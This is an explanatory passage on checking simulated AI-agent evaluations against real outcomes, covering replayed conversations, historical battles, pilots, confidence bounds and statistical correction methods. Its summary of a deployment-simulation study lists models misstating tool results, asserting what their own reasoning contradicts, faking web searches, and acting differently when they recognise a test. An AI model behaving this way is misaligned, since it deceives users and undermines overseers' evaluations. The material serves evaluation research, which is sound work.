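Anthropic described a second phase of the real shop in December 2025. This phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added better tools for tracking customers and stock, as well as another AI agent as manager. The business expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having money-losing weeks. Employees could still lead it into mistakes. The agents were keen on a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance until someone pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

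The difference between the simulated profit and the real shop's loss doesn't measure the simulation's error, because the model, tools, goods and length of the test all differed, and the first phase had only one real shop. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers, since many of them enjoyed trying to trick an AI shopkeeper. It is also hard to tell what caused the improvement between the two phases, because the models, tools and management changed together. A paired trial would give the same model the same tools, stock and starting money in the simulation and in real shops, and would need several shops with ordinary customers.

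## Where real outcomes can come from

Opening several real shops to test one agent is expensive, but a company that already serves customers has records of thousands of real conversations. Evaluators can also use past events, exercises, live pilots and incident reports. People rarely make these records to test an AI agent, so every kind lacks some information an evaluator would want.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

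Old conversations show how customers reacted to the old agent, which may have said different things from the new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to partly avoid this problem. The researchers pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. A grading model then counts the replies that show each known kind, and their share of all the new replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

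This method, called deployment simulation, needs no simulated customer, because real people wrote the messages that the new model answers. However, each run stops after one reply. The shop with the kettle could use it to see whether a new agent refuses the refund, but not whether the customer then accepts store credit or hangs up. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. But they were counting bad replies, and a shop also needs to know how the conversation ends.

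The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5-series models, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, so the real rates of misbehaviour describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

The researchers filed their first forecast for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed a second version on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The results below come from the second version. The forecasts for the earlier models are reconstructions.

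The best-known result comes from OpenAI's comparison of deployment simulation with an existing set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in the rate of nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. When the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had given a bad reply to the prompts on that subject, so they predicted no change.

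Deployment simulation's advantage over the prompts is smaller for GPT-5.4, the one release with a blind forecast. Both methods got the direction right for seven of the nine kinds of content across changes of all sizes. On the four large changes, deployment simulation got the direction right all four times and the prompts twice.

### Errors in the predicted rates

The method also predicts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. The table shows rates for five of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

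| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

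The forecast correctly predicted that misstated tool results would rise, and they tripled. But it also predicted that the calculator trick would become rarer. The trick became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Over 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A harder test compares the forecast with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed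 by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation's set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the software generating the replies differed from the software that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this.

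Another advantage of real messages is that they don't look like a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to read complete transcripts and judge which came from tests. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. For deployment simulation, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

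Tools are the main difficulty. An agent that edits files or sends requests depends on things outside the conversation, which researchers can rarely restore exactly as they were. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' outputs. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions. When the simulator had these resources, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent without them. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart. A simulated output can look real and still differ from what the real system would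 have returned, so a developer would also want to compare simulated outputs with real ones.

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's records, but they can apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons, the method used with WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

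### Testing combat models on past battles

Nobody can replay half a war with a new agent, but modellers can give a simulator the starting position of a past battle and see whether it produces the known result. An early example uses the Lanchester equations, in which an army's losses depend on the size of the opposing army. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, tested this version on the American capture of the island of Iwo Jima:

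$$\frac{dM}{dt}=P(t)-AN \qquad\qquad \frac{dN}{dt}=-BM$$

Here $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of American and Japanese troops able to fight, and $P(t)$ is the rate at which fresh American troops join the battle. $A$ is the number of Americans that each Japanese soldier puts out of action per day, and $B$ is the number of Japanese that each American puts out of action per day. If $A$ were 0.05, for example, 20,000 Japanese troops would cause 1,000 American losses on the first day. The second equation has no term for reinforcements, which suits a garrison on a surrounded island.

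The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) calls the fit between computed and actual figures reasonable, and a later note, *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”*, found that the fit remained after corrections to the data. But neither equation includes ammunition, food or water, so a good fit for Iwo Jima can't show how a shortage would change the fighting.

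The equations did worse in other campaigns. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) reports that data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War do not fit the square law's assumptions. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reports that neither the square law nor the other standard version fits the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. Anyone who had accepted the equations after Iwo Jima would therefore have trusted them in campaigns where they do not fit.

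The US Army also used the Ardennes to test a full campaign simulator. In December 1944, German forces broke through the American line there before Allied reinforcements drove them back. *Ardennes Campaign Simulation* (Bauman, 1996) describes how the Army's Concepts Analysis Agency ran a version of its Concepts Evaluation Model on the campaign 16 times. The analysts entered the real starting positions and the day each unit joined the fighting, then let the model's rules determine the rest.

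| Result over the campaign | Simulation compared with history |
|---|---|
| Furthest German advance | Similar |
| Allied counterattack | Considerably faster |
| German tanks lost | Almost double |
| German casualties | About 44% higher |
| American and British casualties | About 12% higher |
| American and British artillery lost | Almost none, against 195 guns |
| German ammunition used | Much higher |

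The model may have matched the furthest German advance for the wrong reason. Kennedy, in *The Failure of German Logistics During the German Ardennes Offensive of 1944*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, blames the defeat on a supply system that could not properly equip, fuel, arm and move the troops. Bauman does not mention fuel and says the model does not explicitly represent how logistics affects movement. Something else must have stopped the simulated Germans, perhaps the Allied reinforcements, which arrived on their historical dates. An agent commanding the German side in this model would then gain nothing by capturing a fuel depot.

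Bauman noticed that the simulated armies never "pause for breath" as the real ones did, and he suggested slowing any force that has been advancing for a long time. If the real armies paused because they ran out of fuel, this rule might reproduce the pauses in this campaign. But it would also slow an army that had plenty of fuel. Similarly, lowering Red's firing rate in the missile example gave the right result for only one agent.

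He warned against adjusting the model to fit the Ardennes and then claiming that it predicts better, and the agency planned to test the changes on the 1943 Battle of Kursk. Christopher Lawrence, who heads the Dupuy Institute and managed the construction of both databases, writes in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) that the Kursk test never happened. He calls the Ardennes test one of the few real validations of a combat model by anyone outside his institute.

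A common objection to testing a model against history is that history supplies only one outcome, which may have been a fluke. The Dupuy Institute's *Battles versus Campaigns (for Validation)* (2019) replies that the Ardennes campaign contains more than 2,000 division-days of combat, and that analysts can compare the model with each of them. The Army compared only totals, so it did not test the models that calculate losses in single engagements. The reply works well for those models, but less well for a limit that affected the whole campaign, because all the German divisions drew on the same fuel supply and had the same weather. The division-days are therefore close to a single case for checking how a fuel shortage stops an offensive.

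The 1991 Gulf War provides a rougher check. In the Dupuy Institute's *Let’s talk about artillery shells*, Lawrence recounts that the agency's models estimated the ammunition needed, the Army staff doubled the estimate, and the Army shipped at least ten times what it used. On those figures, the models' estimate was at least five times the amount used. Lawrence heard part of this in a meeting, so the factor is uncertain, but the error is in the same direction as in the Ardennes.

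### When the agent already knows the result

An old battle that works well for testing a simulator can be a bad test of an agent, because the agent may already know what happened. A language model was probably trained on many accounts of the Ardennes offensive. If it commands the Allied side, it may hold the right crossroads because it remembers which ones mattered. Its score would then be too high, and the error could differ between agents, since some remember more history than others. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research finding that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably help.

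One study used a war in the Middle East that began after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, such as Qatar's halt to energy production on 2 March. At each moment, the models received only news published up to then and answered questions about what would follow. The researchers could later check the answers to 42 of these questions against events. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors.

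Li and colleagues do not present the study as a forecasting benchmark, partly because the war was still going on and the right answer to some questions was "not yet" rather than "no". The 42 questions concern eight days of one war, so a single surprise could make many answers wrong together. The researchers selected the moments knowing which events had turned out to be important, which may have given the models a hint. Such a test also becomes less useful over time, as newer models are trained on news of what happened.

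Like other records of past events, this one can be used to check the models' forecasts but not their orders, because nothing the models wrote affected the war. For example, if an agent would have attacked a depot that nobody attacked in reality, the record does not show what would have happened next.

### Exercises and staged trials

In an exercise, the agent acts, and instruments or observers can measure what follows. But safety rules constrain what it can do, and most of them do not apply in the situation the evaluators care about. For example, the rules for practice dogfights with the X-62A, the AI-flown F-16, banned head-on attacks.

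To make a fair comparison, evaluators should first put the exercise's rules into the simulator. If the simulated and real results still differ, something else is wrong. If they agree, evaluators can remove the safety rules from the simulator to estimate what would happen without them, but the exercise provides no evidence for that estimate.

An exercise can also leave out what the simulator left out. Suppose the navy in the missile example tests both agents for five days against a unit that plays Red with simulated practice missiles. Red would not have run out of missiles in that time, so the results match the faulty simulator's exactly. A longer exercise helps only if the organisers limit Red to 100 missiles plus 10 more a day, because simulated missiles never run out by themselves. An exercise therefore can't reveal a shortage that the organisers did not think to include.

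Trials with paid participants have a similar weakness, because people who are paid to play customers have a reason to stay to the end.

### Live pilots and incidents

In a live pilot, an agent does the real job on a small scale. Its customers have their own money and their own reasons to leave, so the pilot includes limits that nobody thought to simulate. The operator can also count every attempt and calculate a success rate. Nubank, for example, measured the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human.

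Pilot deployments usually have safeguards that full deployment would not, so evaluators must decide how to count cases where a safeguard was used. Suppose an agent serves 1,000 customers. It succeeds with 700 and fails with 260, and staff take over the other 40 conversations because they expect a costly mistake. Leaving out those 40 gives a success rate of 73 per cent. Without staff, the rate could have been anywhere from 70 to 74 per cent, and was probably near the lower end because staff took over the conversations that seemed to be going badly. The decision changes the success rate by at most four percentage points, but those 40 conversations could include nearly all the costly mistakes the agent would have made without staff.

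Incident reports describe harm that happened outside an experiment. They can disprove the claim that an agent never does something, and they may record how an attacker got in and how long the defenders took to react. They don't give the success rate of attacks, because failed attempts usually go unreported. Suppose investigators know of 12 networks that attackers broke into with the help of AI agents. The success rate would be 60 per cent if the attackers tried 20 networks and 0.1 per cent if they tried 12,000, but the reports would be the same. The true number of break-ins may also be higher than 12, because some successful attacks go unnoticed.

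For the same reason, incident counts can't show which agents are more dangerous. If one model appears in ten reports and another in two, the first may be more dangerous, or attackers may use it more often. A company that logs every attack on its own network can also count the attacks that failed, but it will rarely know which model an attacker used.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

Evaluators often want to show that a failure is rare, and a run without failures proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies

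$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. This value of $p$ is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. To support a claim that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials, evaluators therefore need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Even then, a service that handles a million conversations a day could fail in up to 1,000 of them.

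Few exercises reach those numbers. If all 21 of the X-62A's test flights had gone perfectly, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 14 per cent. The teams also kept changing the software, so the flights did not all test the same agent. Fifty conversations with real customers without a failure would give an upper bound of 6 per cent.

The rule holds only if testers notice every failure, which is a strong assumption when nobody knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues, who searched for new kinds of misbehaviour, assumed that their audit would reliably find a kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds that occur more than about 29 times per million, whereas the simple rule would have given a limit of about 4 per million. They also note that a catastrophic failure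 that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Trials that resemble one another provide less evidence than independent trials. For example, if 3,000 conversations come from the same 30 customers, each customer's habits affect 100 conversations on average.

### What to record

A score alone is of little use for checking a simulator because it does not show which limits applied. The table lists what evaluators should record, using the missile defence and the shop as examples.

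| What to record | Missile defence | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt, including those that failed or that someone stopped | All attacks on the depot | All conversations, including dropped calls |
| The opponent's or customer's stocks over time | Red's 100 missiles and what is left each day | How much time the customer has |
| Resupply and outside help, and what the agent did to them | Ten missiles a day until the depot falls | Whether the bank reverses the payment |
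| The agent's own limits | 220 interceptors | Refunds that need a manager's approval |
| Rules that apply only to the trial | Areas closed to firing | Staff who can take over |
| The agent's version, instructions, tools and information | What its radar can see | Which records it can open |
| The result, judged independently of the simulator's scoring | Damage to the port | Whether the customer got what the policy allows |

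The opponent's stocks need their own entry because an observer cannot work them out from its actions. For the first five days, Red fires 20 missiles a day whether it has 100 or an endless supply. If it later fires fewer, the observer cannot tell from the launches alone whether Red is running out or saving missiles for a better target.

The builders of the Ardennes database recorded daily ammunition use in tons, in four categories, for each division, corps and army, because the Army used its models partly to decide how many shells to buy. *The Ardennes Campaign Simulation Data Base (ACSDB)* says that they worked in archives and libraries in the United States, Britain and West Germany. They could look up both sides' figures because the war had ended four decades earlier, whereas planners who face a current opponent have only estimates of its stocks.

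A rough estimate may still be enough to choose between agents. In the missile example, with everything else unchanged, agent B does better than A whenever Red starts with fewer than 240 missiles. If intelligence officers estimate the stock at between 80 and 150, the navy can choose B without knowing the exact number. If they estimate between 150 and 350, either agent could be better, and the navy needs more information to choose.

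## Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

A few real trials give only an imprecise success rate, but statisticians can combine them with thousands of simulated runs to correct for possible error in the simulated rate. An older method, from the study of physical systems, estimates how the simulator's error changes with the test conditions. A newer one, prediction-powered inference, corrects only the average success rate and needs far fewer assumptions.

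### A simulator with its own error term

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan wrote for scientists who adjust a model until its output fits their observations. These scientists usually went on to predict with the fitted values as if they were certain. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method keeps track of the remaining uncertainty about those values, and it tries to correct the errors that remain even when the values fit as well as they can. Its central equation is

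$$z_i=\rho\,\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+e_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a real observation made under conditions $x_i$. The parameters $\theta$ are inputs to the simulator whose exact values are unknown, and $\eta(x_i,\theta)$ is the simulator's prediction. The factor $\rho$ scales that prediction, $\delta(x_i)$ is the discrepancy under conditions $x_i$, and $e_i$ is random noise.

In the lecture slides *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, Vaidyanathan (2014) gives the example of choosing a dose for a new drug. The conditions are the size of the tablets, how often the patient takes them and how quickly they release the drug. The parameters are the rates at which the drug moves between parts of the body. Researchers can't set those rates, so they learn about them from the concentration of the drug in blood or urine.

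The method is Bayesian, so the analyst first writes down how plausible each value of the unknowns is (the prior) and then updates this with the data (to get the posterior). The discrepancy is harder to handle than a parameter because it is a whole curve. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, under which the discrepancy is likely to be similar in similar conditions. An error measured in one set of conditions then helps a lot in estimating the error in similar conditions, but almost not at all in very different ones.

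The researchers tested the method on a 1993 radiation release at Tomsk-7 in Russia. The simulator was a simple formula for how a plume spreads and settles, and the unknown parameters were how much radioactive material was released and how fast it settled. They fitted the model to between 10 and 25 of the 695 ground measurements and checked its predictions at 670 other places. Evaluators have much the same aim when they use a few real trials, which are harder to run, to correct simulated scores.

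### Two explanations that fit equally well

Fitting the equation does not reveal how much of the simulator's error comes from wrong parameters and how much from the discrepancy. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, explains why with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The simulator assumes that work is $\beta x$, where $x$ is the effort and $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction, so it produces

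$$\frac{0.65x}{1+0.05x}$$

Suppose first that the analyst ignores the discrepancy and fits a straight line. The table gives the estimates of $\beta$, with their standard deviations in brackets.

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
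| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 11 measurements at efforts from 2 to 6, the true value lies five standard deviations from the estimate. With 91 measurements, it lies 17 standard deviations away, so the extra data only make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

Adding a discrepancy removes this false confidence but creates a new problem. For any value of $\beta$, some discrepancy makes the equation match the real machine perfectly. Here are two of the possible explanations:

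| Effort | Real work | Discrepancy if $\beta=0.65$ | Discrepancy if $\beta=0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | +0.18 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | +0.17 |
| 20 | 6.50 | −6.50 | −3.50 |

If all the measurements are at efforts up to 4, they fit both explanations equally well. The choice then depends on the prior, and a prior concentrated on discrepancies close to zero will tend to lead to 0.50, which is wrong. The missile example has the same ambiguity, since A's 90 hits fit a firing rate of 15 a day with no discrepancy or a rate of 20 with a discrepancy of minus 30 hits. The scale factor adds another ambiguity, because the machine's data determine only the product $\rho\beta$. A scale of 1.3 and an efficiency of 0.5 therefore fit the data as well as a scale of 1 and an efficiency of 0.65.

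The ambiguity has little effect on predictions within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, both explanations give the right answer, and O'Hagan shows that the prediction improves with more measurements. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction. Outside the range, more data of the same kind don't help, because far from any measurement the estimated discrepancy returns to zero and the prediction relies on the simulator alone. At an effort of 20, the prediction is 13 or 10 units of work, depending on $\beta$, but the real machine produces 6.5.

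Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that they could recover the true efficiency only by adding realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. They specified that the discrepancy is zero when there is no effort, starts off flat, and then becomes increasingly negative. Someone who knows about friction could specify this without measuring anything, and no number of measurements alone could have supplied it. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) makes the same point about the method in general but still calls it the gold standard for predicting within the range of the data.

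*Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) reports that fitting several kinds of output together helps with this problem. In the missile example, a record of Red's daily launches would show the rate falling halfway through A's campaign, which no constant firing rate can explain. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes another approach, which defines the true parameters as those that bring the simulator closest to reality. This gives a unique answer, but to a different question. For the machine, it would give an efficiency of 0.565 or 0.529, depending on which efforts the analyst counts, rather than the 0.65 that an engineer would want to know.

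Evaluators often don't need to know the parameters, such as the true patience of a simulated customer. A shop wants to predict how many customers its agent will satisfy, and predicting within the range of conditions it has tried may be enough. The method is still awkward for evaluators for two reasons. The first is that an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) points out that Kennedy and O'Hagan designed the method for simulators that always give the same output for the same input, so evaluators would have to model success rates instead of single results.

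The other difficulty is describing the conditions in numbers. A shop might be able to estimate how the discrepancy changes with the size of a refund, but it would struggle to do the same for the way a customer explains a problem. Fifty trials are also too few to estimate a discrepancy that depends on dozens of such features.

### Correcting only the average

Prediction-powered inference avoids these difficulties. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have machine-learning predictions for many cases but reliable measurements for only a few. Astronomers, for example, may have people classify a small number of galaxies as spiral or not and let a program classify the rest. Treating the program's classifications as true would build its mistakes into the result, but using only the human ones would waste most of the data.

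For an agent, the simulated result takes the place of the prediction. Evaluators run $N$ simulated tasks and also carry out $n$ paired trials, each both in the simulator and in the world. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-S_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated result. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average of real minus simulated results in the paired trials, so it estimates the average discrepancy. If the simulator overstates performance, the first term is too high and the second is, on average, negative by the same amount. The correction works whatever causes the simulator's error. The idea is older than machine learning, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

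The remaining error is due to chance, and its typical size is the standard error:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(R-S)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{var}(S)}{N}}$$

The variance, written var, measures how much a quantity differs from one task to the next. With the real trials alone, the standard error is $\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(R)/n}$. With plenty of simulated runs, the correction therefore helps if $R-S$ varies less than $R$. For that, the simulator has to predict which tasks the agent will fail, because matching the average isn't enough.

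### Fifty paired trials at the shop

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 80 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 39 times in the simulator (78 per cent) and 29 times with real customers (58 per cent). The real success rate in these trials is 20 points lower than the simulated one, so the corrected estimate is 80 minus 20, or 60 per cent.

How far to trust this figure depends on which trials succeeded. The table shows two ways of reaching the same totals.

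| Result of the paired trial | Good simulator | Poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 29 | 24 |
| Success only in the simulator | 10 | 15 |
| Success only with the real customer | 0 | 5 |
| Failure in both | 11 | 6 |

In each trial, $R-S$ is −1, 0 or 1. Its variance is the share of trials in which the two results differ, minus the square of the average difference. For the good simulator that is $10/50-0.2^2=0.16$, and for the poor one it is $20/50-0.2^2=0.36$. The variance of the 2,000 simulated results is $0.8\times0.2$, also 0.16. The standard errors are therefore

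$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{50}+\frac{0.16}{2000}}=0.057 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.36}{50}+\frac{0.16}{2000}}=0.085$$

or 5.7 and 8.5 percentage points. The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 58 per cent with a standard error of 7.0 points. With the good simulator, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is within about 11 points of its estimate, compared with 14 points for the real trials alone and 17 with the poor simulator.

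The poor simulator makes the estimate worse because its results barely reflect which customers are difficult. The simulated and real trials both succeeded in 24 of 50 cases, and about 23 would be expected by chance if their results were unrelated. Subtracting the simulated results from the real ones therefore mostly adds noise. With 27 shared successes, the corrected estimate would be about as precise as one from the real trials alone.

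With the good simulator, an unlimited number of simulated runs would reduce the standard error only from 5.73 to 5.66 points, because nearly all the error comes from having just 50 pairs.

### Giving the simulator less weight

*PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that inaccurate predictions can make the original method worse than using the real data alone. Its remedy is to give the predictions a weight $\lambda$ that depends on how useful they are. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes out the weighted estimate, which in the notation used here is

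$$\hat R_\lambda=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda S_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\lambda S_i)$$

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The weight that makes the standard error smallest is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(R,S)}{\operatorname{var}(S)\,(1+n/N)}$$

The covariance, cov, measures how much the two results rise and fall together. When each result is either a success or a failure, it is the share of trials in which both are successes minus the product of the two success rates. The good simulator's covariance is $0.58-0.78\times0.58=0.128$, so its weight is 0.73. The poor simulator's covariance is 0.028, which gives a weight of 0.16.

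| Method | Good simulator | Poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials alone | 58%, standard error 7.0 | 58%, standard error 7.0 |
| Simple correction | 60%, standard error 5.7 | 60%, standard error 8.5 |
| Weighted correction | 59%, standard error 5.5 | 58%, standard error 6.9 |

Weighting stops the poor simulator from making the estimate worse but leaves almost no gain. The 50 paired trials and 2,000 simulated runs together give about as precise an estimate as 51 real trials. Even this gain is doubtful, because the shop has to estimate the weight from the same 50 pairs.

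The correlation $r$ between simulated and real results across tasks limits how many real trials a simulator can save. With unlimited simulated runs and the best weight, the number of real trials needed for a given precision falls by a fraction $r^2$. The good simulator, with a correlation of 0.62, could save at most 39 per cent of the real trials, and the poor one, with a correlation of 0.13, about 2 per cent. Halving the number of real trials would take a correlation of 0.71.

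The robot studies that reported correlations above 0.9 mostly compared average results across agents. A simulator can rank eight agents perfectly without predicting which tasks any one of them will fail, so developers can't use a published correlation across agents to estimate how many real trials they will save.

Even with the correction, 50 pairs per agent are too few to confirm a seven-point lead. If two agents' corrected scores each have a standard error of 5.7 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 8 points. To estimate one agent's success rate to within three points, the shop would need about 1,040 real trials, or about 680 paired trials with the good simulator and unlimited simulated runs.

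### SureSim's tests on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm and called their method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They used up to about 2,100 other 3D models from an existing collection for the additional simulated runs.

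To make the paired results agree more closely, the researchers used the same random seed in both settings, since some agents choose their movements partly at random. For each real starting position, they also ran the simulator from 20 positions within a two-centimetre square and averaged the results. A single simulated run is a noisy predictor of a single real one, and extra simulated runs are easy to add.

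Badithela and colleagues' first agent had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The robot tried each object from five positions and earned partial credit for completing part of the task. The researchers then drew 60 of the 120 objects at random, applied the method, and repeated this 100 times. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged about 0.7. The agent's average score was 0.25 on the real robot and 0.19 in the matching simulations, so the simulator underestimated the agent's performance.

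With 700 additional simulated objects, the 90 per cent confidence interval was 0.160 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Getting an interval that narrow from real trials alone would take about 82 objects instead of 60, which fits the paper's reported saving of more than 25 per cent. The standard-error formula predicts a larger reduction in width, about a quarter instead of 14 per cent. But that formula is an approximation for large samples, while SureSim's intervals are guaranteed to be valid for any number of trials.

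The guarantee has some value. In a separate test, the researchers used one version of the simulator in place of the real world so that they knew the true answer. As they added simulated runs, the intervals from a rival method without the guarantee contained that answer less often.

The second agent, $\pi_0$, is a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had trained further on seven objects. When they placed objects at four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved a little over 20 per cent of the real trials. When they left out the fourth position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation added nothing.

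| $\pi_0$, average of 100 draws | Four positions | Three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Real score | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Simulated score, same objects | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Simulated score, additional objects | 0.772 | 0.928 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real minus simulated | 0.090 | 0.029 |

At the first three positions the agent nearly always succeeded, so a simulator had little left to predict. The difference between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did, and no version of SureSim gave a narrower interval than the real trials alone. This makes it hard to use a simulator to certify a very reliable agent, because the simulator can help only if it predicts where the rare failures will occur.

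If each of the four positions had an equal share of the trials, the averages imply that $\pi_0$ scored only about 0.35 at the fourth position on the real robot and 0.48 in simulation. The simulator helped with four positions largely because its scores were also lower at this hard position, but the researchers could have learned that the position was hard from a few real trials. On the same assumption, running exactly a quarter of the real trials at each position would have cut the variance of the estimate by more than half, while the simulator cut it by about a third. Evaluators who already know which tasks are hard should therefore use that knowledge to plan their real trials before they pay for a simulator.

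A low correlation between simulated and real results does not prove that a simulator is inaccurate. Suppose every customer is equally difficult and the agent succeeds with 60 per cent of them by chance, both in the simulator and in the shop. The simulator is perfect, yet its result for one customer doesn't help predict the real result for that customer. It therefore doesn't make the estimate from prediction-powered inference more precise, because the method doesn't assume that the simulated average is correct and has to check it with the same few pairs.

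Whether a saving of 20 to 25 per cent is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to build the simulator. For the first agent, the saving was about 20 objects, or roughly 100 runs of the robot. To get it, the researchers had to model 120 objects and copy the robot, cameras, table and lighting. The saving would be more attractive to a company that already has a simulator.

### What the paired trials must have in common

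The correction is right on average only if the paired trials are a random sample of the intended use. Suppose the shop's simulator overstates success by 10 points for the three-quarters of customers with simple returns and by 50 points for the quarter with disputes. The overall discrepancy is minus 20 points. If the shop runs its paired trials only on simple returns because they are easier to test, it will measure a discrepancy of minus 10 points and estimate the success rate at 70 per cent instead of 60.

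The additional simulated runs must also represent the same customers, a condition SureSim did not fully meet. With four positions, $\pi_0$ scored 0.820 in simulation on the researchers' own objects but 0.772 on the additional ones, so the method estimates the real score at about 0.78, even though the real trials averaged 0.825. Part of that gap could be chance, but if the additional objects are harder, the lower figure is an estimate for a different test. Badithela and colleagues say they would ideally draw both sets from one large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, but that no such collection exists.

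A shop could meet the condition more easily. It could take the next 2,050 customers who write in, send a random 50 to the agent, and let its staff serve the rest. It would then build a simulated customer from each person's order and opening message, and test the agent on all 2,050 simulated customers.

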